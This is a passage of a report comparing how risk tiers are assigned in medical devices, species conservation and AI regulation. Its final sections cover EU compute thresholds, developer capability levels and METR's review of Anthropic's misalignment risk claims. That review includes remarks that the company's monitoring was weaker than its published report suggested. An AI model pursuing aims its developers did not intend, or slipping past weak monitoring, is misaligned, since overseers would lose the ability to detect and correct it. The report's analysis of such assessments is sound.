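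A larger study found a weaker relationship using a broader definition of recalls. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11.4% had a class I or class II recall by the end of 2020. Only about 6% of the devices cited predicates with ongoing recalls. The 0.8% whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were about nine percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Devices that cited more predicates were also more likely to be recalled.

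Manufacturers might choose poor predicates because they are easier to match, but some kinds of device are also more likely to fail. A new ventilator has to cite an older ventilator, and both are more likely to have a serious recall than a bandage. Matching devices with similar controls reduces this problem but may not remove it. To look for deliberate choices, researchers could check which predicate manufacturers cited when they had a recalled one and an equally similar one with no recalls.

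### The case for equivalence

The main argument for the 510(k) route is that it avoids needless trials. If a company gives a well-understood infusion pump a brighter screen, doctors would learn very little from an expensive clinical trial. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites evidence that premarket approval is slower and more expensive than the 510(k) route. Karaca-Mandic, a researcher on the larger recall study, says the route "energizes innovation and competition" but needs more guidance on some kinds of submission, according to Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023).

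Comparing recall rates can't show whether premarket approval or the lighter route, 510(k) clearance, is better at catching faults. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimates that 12.6% of devices with 510(k) clearance have a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. But premarket approval is meant for the most dangerous devices, so one would expect more recalls even if the trials worked well.

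The argument works well for the pump but badly for the ASR XL, which had a combination of features found in none of its predicates. After nine months, Australian data showed a high rate of repeat surgery, so Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the hip went on sale.

### Choosing an assessor

In the EU, a manufacturer can choose which notified body to apply to, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. Such a choice would not appear in the records of disputes.

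Red List assessors usually have no product to sell, but they may have strong views about how people should treat a species. Hayward and colleagues distinguish subconscious bias, which they link to assessors' level of experience, from conscious bias, which comes from personal values or agendas. They recommend that assessments of traded species include all dissenting views, such as those of people for and against using the animals. These points are the judgement of experienced conservation scientists, who did not measure how often assessors cheat.

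### Species that governments decline to list

The Red List has no legal force of its own. A government can accept that a species is endangered and still decide not to protect it, so an industry that can't change the scientific category may still be able to stop the government from imposing legal duties.

In Canada, an independent scientific committee assesses each species, and the federal government then decides whether to add it to the legal list. *Biases in legal listing under Canadian endangered species legislation* (Mooers, Prugh and colleagues, 2007) examined the 186 species, subspecies and populations that the committee recommended for listing under the new law up to August 2006. The government listed 156 of them, rejected 21 and sent nine back to the committee.

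| Group | Recommended | Listed | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians and reptiles | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| Birds | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Plants | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| Invertebrates | 19 | 17 | 89% |
| Freshwater fish | 17 | 13 | 76% |
| Marine mammals | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Land mammals | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Marine fish | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The government listed 27 of the 29 fish and mammals that people didn't harvest, but only five of the 29 that they did. The only marine fish it listed was the green sturgeon, which has a "disagreeable taste" and no commercial fishery.

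The government did not list the porbeagle, a shark, even though its numbers had fallen by almost 90%. It estimated that listing the porbeagle would cost the fishing industry between C$865,000 and C$1.82 million over 20 years and eliminate at most eight jobs. Mooers and colleagues conclude that the government had an implicit policy of not listing any marine fish with economic value, "no matter how small".

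The figures strongly suggest that economic interests mattered, but they don't show how. Fishing companies may have lobbied ministers, or the fisheries department may not have wanted the extra work. Officials also routinely estimated the cost of protecting a species but not the benefits of its recovery. For northern mammals, the government's stated reason was that it needed to consult local wildlife boards further. Mooers and colleagues describe the pattern as "consistent with bias".

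The refusals were also legal, because Canadian law gives the government discretion. The porbeagle's scientific category stayed the same, so nobody had manipulated the tier itself. But someone who looked only at the legal list would have thought the shark was in less danger than the scientists did.

The United States has a similar gap. *Conserving imperiled species* (Harris, Reid and colleagues, 2012) found that 40.3% of the American birds on the Red List had no listing under the Endangered Species Act. For most other groups, the share was over 80%. The Center for Biological Diversity gives the totals as 25 birds, 18 mammals, 44 amphibians and 444 invertebrates.

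Much of this gap could exist without political pressure. Harris and colleagues point to a small budget, vague legal definitions and a category called "warranted but precluded", for species that qualify for listing but must wait because others have priority. Species in higher-risk Red List categories were more likely to have legal protection, which is consistent with the agency dealing with the most urgent cases first.

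Politics probably played some part, though. The Conversation's *Three quarters of America's threatened species aren't being protected* reports that the rate of new listings varied greatly with the president. Species waited more than ten years on average to be listed from 1974 to 2003, although the stated maximum was one year, and at least 42 species or subspecies went extinct while waiting. A change of president can affect budgets, priorities and openness to lobbying, but it doesn't suddenly make a bird more or less endangered.

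### Felling trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forests in the southern United States. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to kill the bird or damage its habitat, so a landowner with woodpeckers may be unable to harvest timber. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) explains that landowners in North Carolina could avoid these restrictions by never letting their pines grow old enough to attract the birds.

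The evidence suggests that some did. Lueck and Michael (2004) report that in the 1980s, landowners who were more likely to face restrictions cut their trees at a younger age. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were especially likely to cut timber and to clear-cut it. Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found the effect among industrial landowners but not among other private ones.

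This is better evidence of intent than the device studies provide, because the owners' behaviour varied with the risk of regulation. It still can't show why any particular owner cut a forest early, since timber prices, storms or a need for cash could also lead someone to do so. The effect may not have lasted, since Lueck and Michael found little sign of it in data from the 1990s.

The landowners kept the duties off their own land without changing the woodpecker's tier, and they made the bird's situation worse. The rule gave them a reason to destroy what it was supposed to protect, whereas a rule that leads a company to drop a dangerous feature from its product has worked as intended.

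### The long-tailed macaque

The long-tailed macaque is a South-East Asian monkey that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines. The United States imports about 30,000 a year. In March 2022, IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Endangered under criterion A, because the assessors expected its population to fall by at least half over the next three generations.

The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), whose members include universities and drug companies, objected to the listing. NABR's *Petition Challenging the Red-List Status of Long-Tailed Macaque* (2024) asked IUCN to restore the species' former status of Least Concern and have independent scientists reassess it. It accused the existing assessors of advocacy. NABR had recruited its own scientists to review the listing, so each side could object to how the other's experts were chosen.

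One of NABR's best arguments was about generation length. The assessors had used 13.9 years, which NABR traced to a captive male that lived to 38.5. Using a maximum age of 22 from a wild population, NABR calculated 9.1 years. Criterion A measures decline over three generations, so this change shortened the period from 41.7 years to 27.4. A population that halves in the longer period falls by only about 36.5% in the shorter one, which is enough for Vulnerable but not for Endangered. That decline is also too large for the Least Concern status that NABR wanted, but NABR disputed that the species was declining at all.

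In June, IUCN (2024) published its petitions committee's ruling, which set the generation length at ten years, close to NABR's figure. With that length, NABR's method would project a decline of about 39%, still below the threshold for Endangered. Classifying the species as Endangered therefore depended on evidence that the population was falling faster than the petition's calculation assumed.

Some of that evidence came from a reserve in Cambodia. The assessors compared the first and last counts in a ten-year series and reported a 50% decline. NABR objected that the counts varied widely and that the researchers who analysed them called the population stable. The committee agreed that comparing two counts was the wrong method, and said a fitted curve showed a decline of just under 30%.

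The committee didn't accept the researchers' conclusion that the population was stable. The researchers had used "stable" for any trend that wasn't statistically significant, and 71% of their resampled data sets showed a decline. If the fitted decline continued for three generations, the population would fall by more than 60%. The reserve was also unusually well guarded, so the committee thought declines elsewhere might be at least as large. It considered 71% certainty enough for a "precautionary but realistic" assessment, although scientists usually require 95% before they call a trend significant.

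NABR also argued that a monkey thriving in towns and on farmland couldn't be at risk of extinction. The committee replied that living near people also exposed the macaques to disease, capture and conflict. However, it agreed with NABR that the assessment was poorly organised and shouldn't have used words such as "insidious" and "ominous".

The committee found adequate evidence for the Endangered category but ordered a reassessment within eight months. IUCN would withdraw the listing if the assessors didn't produce an acceptable reassessment. They had to use the ten-year generation length, consider evidence against their conclusion and document how many monkeys people were taking. NABR (2024) welcomed the decision to reassess the species but didn't mention that the committee had found the evidence adequate.

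The new assessment came out in October 2025 and kept the species listed as Endangered. According to Aarhus University's *Research contributes to updating the IUCN Red List for the long-tailed macaque*, the assessors now inferred that the population had already fallen by 50–70% over the past 30 years. The petitions committee approved the assessment. Malene Friis Hansen, who had led the 2022 assessment, also led this one, so NABR didn't get the independent team it had asked for.

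A separate IUCN investigation found no breach of its conflict-of-interest policy (Mongabay, *IUCN upholds long-tailed macaques' endangered status after complaint*, 2025). NABR repeated its allegations of a conflict and publicised a journal article arguing that IUCN had relied on a serious underestimate of the number of macaques (NABR, *New review of long-tailed macaque population recommends two steps*, 2025).

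The category hasn't brought the species legal protection in the United States. The animal rights group PETA petitioned the Fish and Wildlife Service to list the macaque in 2023 and again in 2025, and the agency refused both times. In the most recent refusal, in July 2026, it said the petition lacked "substantial scientific or commercial information" that a listing might be warranted, according to NationofChange's *US declines to protect endangered monkeys used in medical research* (2026). Mongabay reported that people widely attributed the first refusal to lobbying. The industry had a motive, but that doesn't show its lobbying changed the decision.

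Investigators have also accused farms in Cambodia of selling wild macaques as captive-bred, which would be deliberate fraud and not just a convenient description. A US court acquitted a Cambodian official accused of involvement. In October 2026, the CITES secretariat said that it "cannot confirm or rule out" fraud or corruption in the country's trade (Flynn 2026, *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*).

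### Is an open challenge gaming?

NABR was an interested party seeking a lower tier, but its petition wasn't gaming in the sense used here. NABR didn't alter or hide the facts. It published its arguments, and a committee tested them against the criteria and explained its answer. The petition also led the committee to correct the generation length and require better evidence, which improved the assessment. NABR's motives didn't affect whether the captive male was a good guide to wild monkeys.

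Private lobbying lacks most of these protections. If a fishing company persuades a minister in a meeting that a shark shouldn't be listed, scientists may never get to see or answer its argument.

Even an open procedure can bias a scheme if only one side uses it. Suppose assessors put ten species in too high a risk category and ten in one that is too low. An industry challenges the ten that are too high, and the committee correctly lowers eight of them. The list now has 12 errors instead of 20, but ten of the 12 understate the risk. The list as a whole therefore makes wildlife look safer than it is, even though every change was correct.

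Groups such as PETA can push in the other direction, but they are more likely to do so for a monkey than for an obscure snail. Appeals over medical device classes are also one-sided, and the patients who would benefit from a higher class may not know the device exists.

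## AI tiering schemes in operation

In most AI tiering schemes, the organisation that assigns the tier must also carry out the duties that come with it. Under the AI Act, this is the provider. In the United States and Canada, government agencies assign tiers to their own systems, and in New York City, employers decide whether a law on hiring software covers them. The developers of the largest AI models apply levels they wrote themselves. A second assessor rarely looks at the same case. In the two best-documented examples where one did, the assessors disagreed about either the result or the reasons for it.

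### The provider decides first

An AI provider can argue in two ways that its product isn't high-risk. It can say that the product matches no use in Annex III, in which case the Act doesn't require it to write anything down or tell anyone. Or it can accept the match and claim the Article 6(3) exemption. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider claiming the exemption must document its assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to national authorities if they ask.

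Arguing that a product isn't on the list takes less work than claiming an exemption, and mistakes in that argument are harder to find. The company whose scheduler stops offering Sunday shifts could decide that the software only records availability and therefore isn't on the list. An inspector who searched the database for doubtful exemptions wouldn't find it. The number of registered exemptions will therefore understate how often providers decided a borderline product wasn't high-risk.

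National market surveillance authorities can re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply. According to the European Commission, they can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. The history of medical devices suggests that this motive could be difficult to prove.

None of this has a track record yet because lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

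The new dates also give companies a reason to launch early. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launched a CV ranker in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to an identical product launched in January 2028. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

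### Are the guidelines final?

The EU AI Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 June but stayed open until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have adopted one.

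The guidelines won't be binding even in their final version, but the law firm Freshfields expects them to shape what companies and supervisors do and to leave much less room for interpretation (*EU AI Act Unpacked #32*, 2026).

That seems right on some points. For example, appliedAI was unsure whether a bank that looks for money laundering acts on behalf of the police. The European Commission has since given the example of an accounting firm that detects money laundering because the law requires it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its software isn't high-risk under the law enforcement heading. The same reasoning should cover a bank.

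The draft also contains many pairs of similar systems that belong in different tiers. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, picked out the examples about grading and crime in the table below.

| Not high-risk | High-risk | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts visa documents into fixed folders | Also labels documents "useful" or "less useful" | The software judges the evidence |
| Grades exercises in a language app | Grades students at a university | The grade counts towards a qualification |
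| Predicts where crimes will happen | Predicts who will be a victim of crime | The prediction is about a person |
| Compares a traveller's face with their passport photo | Also compares it with a criminal database | The software identifies people as well as confirming who they are |

The systems in each pair should be fairly easy to tell apart, because the difference depends on a feature that an assessor can look for. But a short product description may not be enough. For example, "Software that organises visa files" could describe either system in the first row.

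### How the draft reads the exemption

The Commission wants assessors to read the Article 6(3) conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. Assessors do not have to test the actual risk separately. This gives them one fewer vague question to answer, but it also means a system can qualify for an exception even if some risk remains.

Assessors can still disagree about whether software meets the conditions. The second condition allows software to improve work that a person has already finished, as long as it doesn't produce a materially different result or change anyone's rights or economic position. One of the Commission's examples of acceptable software flags errors in finished work. Suppose such a program finds an arithmetic mistake in a decision to refuse someone a benefit, and the official then grants the benefit, leaving the applicant better off.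 One assessor could say that the official made the change, and another that the software did more than improve the result.

The third condition gives software a larger role, allowing it to compare a finished decision with earlier ones and report a discrepancy. A person may then review the decision and change it. The review has to be "meaningful and comprehensive", and should cover the original evidence as well as the software's output. An official who clears 200 flagged cases in an afternoon probably isn't reviewing them that thoroughly. But the provider has to classify the product before it knows how carefully its customers will review cases.

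Some of the examples are also hard to reconcile with the text around them. Software that scores a natural person's creditworthiness is high-risk, and the European Commission says that sole traders count as "natural persons" in their commercial activity. But in one example, it says that a credit score for the owner of a small business that isn't a legal entity doesn't evaluate a natural person if the software uses only business data. Such an owner, like a plumber who works alone, is legally the same person as the business. One lender could follow the general statement and treat its scoring tool as high-risk, while another could follow the example and conclude that its tool isn't.

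### Products with many uses or many parts

A general-purpose chatbot can rank job applicants even if nobody designed it for that. The European Commission would treat such a product as high-risk if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service won't prevent that classification if the sales material shows a recruiter using the product to compare candidates.

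Assessors now have to judge a company's whole presentation, including its advertisements, manuals and contracts, which makes it harder to reach a lower tier just by wording a system's purpose carefully. But assessors may interpret the same materials differently. Suppose a chatbot's manual forbids ranking applicants, and its website promises to "help every team, from sales to HR". One assessor might decide that the manual clearly excludes this use, while another might decide that the website contradicts the manual.

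The answer also decides whether a customer is misusing the product. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which doesn't count towards its tier. If the provider has excluded recruitment clearly enough, a manager who pastes in 50 CVs is misusing the chatbot. Otherwise, the provider is taken to have intended that use, and the chatbot is high-risk.

The Commission takes a similar approach to products made of several parts. A company might build one program that converts CVs into a standard format, another that extracts each person's experience, and a third that ranks the results. The first could qualify for the exemption on its own, but if the three work together to influence who gets an interview, the Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked steps.

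Without this rule, a provider could split a high-risk product into pieces that each look harmless. It is hard to decide which parts are "genuinely separable". If three companies make the three programs, each may see only its own part, and the employer that connects them may not realise it has created a high-risk system.

### What the 2026 law changed

The Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council kept registration and shortened the entry. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* (2026) still requires the provider to give its contact details, the product's name and purpose, the exemption condition it relies on, and whether the product is on the market.

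The entry no longer has to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the countries where the system was available. Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the earlier wording, which required both. The provider now keeps the reasoning in its own files. The European Parliament and Council say the simpler entry is more proportionate and doesn't weaken protection.

The summary of grounds was probably the most useful item for studying consistency. If two companies register similar tools for sorting benefit claims and both enter "preparatory task", the database will show the same grounds for both, even if one has a careful argument that its tool never evaluates a claim and the other copied a competitor's entry. A researcher could still find similar products whose providers relied on different conditions, but the database won't include products that their providers decided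 weren't on the list at all.

The law also rewrote the definition of "safety component", a term that caused trouble in both appliedAI's survey and the questionnaire study. Lawmakers accepted that the old definition wasn't clear enough for providers to apply. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

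That exception may bring back much of the original difficulty. Freshfields describes an example from the May draft, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but a fault could produce carbon monoxide. One engineer could say the fault wouldn't endanger anyone because the appliance's other protections would catch it. A more cautious engineer could disagree, and a better definition of "safety function" wouldn't settle their disagreement.

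The law changed where the duties for AI in machinery come from without changing its tier. It moved the EU's machinery rules to a part of Annex I to which most of the AI Act doesn't directly apply. AI safety components in machines can still be high-risk, but their detailed requirements will come through machinery law. As with metal-on-metal hips, someone who tracked only the tier would miss the change.

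### High-impact labels in American agencies

American federal agencies, except the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, must publish inventories of how they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, also requires them to identify "high-impact" uses. In a memo, OMB directs agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for these uses. Each agency assigns the label to its own systems.

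GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. In 2024, when the labels were "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", agencies flagged 351 uses, or 16.5%.

The test had changed in the meantime. A use qualified under the Biden administration if the AI's output controlled or "significantly" influenced an outcome, but the Trump administration requires the output to be "the principal basis" for it. A tool that gives a caseworker one of several reasons to refuse a benefit could meet the first test but not the second.

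Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both inventories under the same agency and name. Agencies had flagged 207 of these in 2024. They kept the label for 175, removed it from 32, and added it to eight others. If the total was about 1,000, kappa is roughly 0.87, which would be very good agreement for two independent assessors.

But these assessors weren't independent. The same agency usually labelled the system both times and could see its earlier answer, so the figure is mostly evidence that labels are stable. It also leaves out 144 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, which have no match in 2025 because agencies retired them, renamed them or lost track of them. Some agencies don't give their uses permanent identification numbers, so a use that changed both its name and its label would look like one system disappearing and another arriving.

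For more than half of the 32 downgrades, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. These downgrades seem to reflect the new rule more than corrections of old mistakes. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded systems include machine learning that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. An agent presumably reads a tip before acting on it, so the software may not be the principal basis for the action. However, a tip that the software ranks last might go unread for a long time.

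### Do similar uses get the same label?

The share of high-impact uses varies widely between agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had most of the high-impact uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services had very few despite having the largest inventory. According to Brookings, both have many health and medical uses, 166 at Veterans Affairs and 89 at Health and Human Services.

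The two departments may be applying different standards, but they also do different work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, so its software is more likely to affect a particular patient. NASA gave a similar explanation for having just one high-impact use out of 425, saying that most of its AI was for research and that three possible high-impact uses it had considered did not meet the criteria. To tell whether the standards differ, someone would have to ask officials from several agencies to classify the same descriptions of AI uses.

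The inventory identifies the borderline cases. Certain kinds of use are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use isn't. Agencies did this for 110 uses, about one for every four they labelled high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies again relied on the "principal basis" test, which she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, thinks the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

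Friedler's question would be easier to answer consistently, but it would also put far more systems in the high-impact tier. For example, a program that turns a claimant's handwritten form into text would count because it is part of the process, though few people would want the same duties to apply to it as to a program that scores the claim.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the risk management practices to high-impact uses or stop using them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, while others had reclassified uses. The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory months late, and FedScoop (2026) found that it had also changed which systems it listed as in operation and retired others.

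The timing of the reclassifications is suspicious, because removing a label is much easier than testing a system. But a deadline also makes people review entries they had filled in hastily. An official who had labelled a research prototype high-impact "to be safe" might have been right to change it in April. The agencies' written reasons would help to distinguish corrections from attempts to avoid testing, if someone outside the agency checked them.

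Classifying a system as high-impact also hasn't guaranteed that agencies meet the requirements for that tier. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required risk-management information. Agencies may have done some of the required work without reporting it, but the public can't tell whether they did.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many ordinary commercial products on a form instead of listing each use, but agencies must still list a product individually if they decide it is high-impact. An agency that wrongly decides a product isn't high-impact may therefore also omit the entry that would let someone notice the mistake.

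No published audit seems to have re-examined the high-impact labels. Before the label existed, the GAO audited the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. Any percentage calculated from the inventories may therefore be unreliable, but the audit doesn't show how often agencies choose the wrong tier.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

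Canada's federal government uses a point score in place of much of this judgement. A department that wants to automate a decision fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The questions cover topics including the kind of decision, the people affected, the data, and whether the effects can be reversed. Each answer is worth points, and the total as a share of the maximum determines the impact level.

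| Share of maximum score | Impact level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I (little or no impact) |
| 26–50% | II (moderate) |
| 51–75% | III (high) |
| 76–100% | IV (very high) |

The level then determines the duties. For example, a person has to make the final decision at levels III and IV, but the system can make it at levels I and II.

The questionnaire also awards points for precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system that scored 55% would then fall from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The 80% threshold therefore creates a second cut-off where one generous answer can change the tier.

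Two people who give the same answers will always get the same level. This removes disagreement about how to combine the evidence, which caused much of the difference between the rules for threatened species. People can still disagree about the answers, such as whether the effects of a wrongly refused permit are "reversible" or only "likely to be reversible". But a single answer moves the total only slightly, so these disagreements should matter mainly for systems near a boundary between levels.

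A points system can also hide one serious danger among many reassuring answers, as Florida's system did for the southern bluefin tuna. An official who knows how the scoring works can see which answers would bring the total below 50%. Departments have to publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can check the individual answers, which the EU database will not allow. Researchers could also ask two teams in a department to fill in the questionnaire separately for the same system, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

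### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. They must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit results. The scheme has only two tiers, covered and not covered, and the employer decides which one applies.

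A tool is covered if it "substantially" assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If a bank gives equal weight to a score, an interview and a reference, the tool isn't covered. It probably is covered if recruiters in practice reject everyone with a low score before the interview, but only the bank knows whether they do.

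In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates.

That is under 5% of the employers, but the compliance rate is unknown. An employer might have published nothing because it broke the law, because it didn't use such tools, or because it used one and decided that the law didn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell these possibilities apart. The law had made little information public, too little to work out how many employers had put themselves in the wrong tier.

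*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, provided a more direct test. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

This is one of the few times two public bodies have assessed the same companies under an AI law. If the 17 cases were each at a different company and included the one the city had found, the two reviews agreed on only 16 of the 32 companies. Kappa would then be about 0.06, barely better than chance.

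The auditors found only "potential" violations, so they may have flagged too many, and some of the websites may have changed between the two reviews. The reviewers were also judging compliance, and coverage was only part of that. Still, a few borderline cases can't explain the gap between one and 17. From its own review, the city could have concluded that almost every company was obeying the law.

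Complaints didn't correct this either, because the department received only two about such tools in the two years the audit covered. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters were misdirected. Most applicants also have no way of knowing that software rejected them, so few would complain even if the helpline directed every call correctly.

An AI system's tier depends on whose rules apply. Software that scores job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act even if the recruiter treats the score as one factor among several. An American agency using the same software could argue that the score wasn't the principal basis for its decisions. A New York employer could put it outside the city's law by giving the score no more weight than the interview.

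### Counting computing power

For general-purpose models, EU law uses a threshold that takes much less judgement to apply. The AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents.

Engineers can estimate the figure with a simple formula. For most language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

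6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

This is just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take the total to 1.02 × 10^25 and put it above.

Two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer, which is less likely when they have to interpret "significant harm" or "principal basis". But the threshold has borderline cases. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept estimates accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for the smaller model could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. The result can also depend on whether an engineer remembers to count the computing power used to produce synthetic training data.

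The larger problem is validity, because a model's danger can change much more than the number of operations used to train it. A developer could remove every virology paper from the training data and make a model much less useful to someone planning a biological attack, while using about the same computing power. Better training methods let later models match earlier ones with fewer operations. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer after training.

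Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes from such problems that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain for a fixed threshold to work well. Heim and Koessler (2024) accept many of the same limitations in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but think computing power is useful as a first filter. Developers can calculate it before training a model, and a threshold based on it exempts the many small developers whose models are unlikely to be the most capable.

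The argument for using the threshold as a filter seems stronger, as long as somebody looks more closely afterwards. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. These decisions will need the judgement that the threshold was supposed to avoid, but only for some models.

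### When a developer can't rule a capability out

The leading developers also have their own tiers, based on what a model can do. For example, they test whether it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards if it could. Such capabilities are more closely related to danger than the number of operations used to train the model, but they are much harder to measure. Developers cannot have someone try to make a weapon, so they rely on exams, expert opinion and trials of harmless steps in the process.

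In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which it had not used for any earlier model. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, explained that the company had not determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold for that level but, unlike with earlier models, could not clearly rule this out. The company did rule out the need for Level 4.

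OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), it treated the new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and called the decision precautionary.

In both cases the company took on extra work on the basis of uncertain evidence, so neither is an example of gaming to reach a lower tier. The approach resembles the IUCN committee's "precautionary but realistic" treatment of the macaque. Assessors now have to agree on how much evidence it takes to rule out the dangerous capability, instead of whether the model has it.

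Assessors can accept the same test result and still place a model in different tiers. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that experts usually get right. One assessor might say that the model would still leave a novice stuck at several steps, so it could not provide serious help. Another might point out that the novice could ask again, or that a more persistent tester might have got better answers.

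The level a model is assigned also depends on how good the tests are. A company whose weak tests always produce low scores may wrongly rule out a capability, while a company whose tests are inconclusive would have to choose the higher level even for a harmless model. Each company also writes its own definitions, so "High" at OpenAI and level 3 at Anthropic aren't equivalent. Two companies could give the same model different levels while each applies its own rules correctly.

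### METR's second assessment

Outsiders seldom get enough information to repeat a developer's assessment. In one exception, the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend, known as misalignment (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026).

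METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Because their reasons differ, the two assessors might disagree about the tier of a future model without either changing its mind. Good safeguards might keep the risk low even as models improve, but if the risk is low only because the models are limited, the verdict could stop being true as soon as Anthropic trains a much more capable one.

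METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. An outside expert with only the published report would have lacked facts that influenced METR's opinion, and might have agreed with Anthropic for the wrong reasons.

The review is only one assessment of one company's claim, and METR was unsure of its own answer. It wasn't confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

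## Procedures that make assignments more consistent

Two Red List assessors can read the same uncertain evidence and publish different categories, because each has to reduce it to a single figure. In *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2000) proposed a method that keeps the criteria and thresholds the same but has assessors enter a range of plausible values for each quantity, usually with a best estimate. Assessors then carry these ranges through the criteria, which gives either one category or a range of plausible ones.

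The Red List guidelines from IUCN (2024) give an example of a species that lives in three oceans, with 1941 and 2001 three generations apart:

| Ocean | Mature individuals in 1941 | Mature individuals in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 8,000–10,000 | 4,000–6,000 |
| Atlantic | 7,000–8,000 | 8,000–10,000 |
| Indian | 10,000–15,000 | 1,500–2,500 |
| Total | 25,000–33,000 | 13,500–18,500 |

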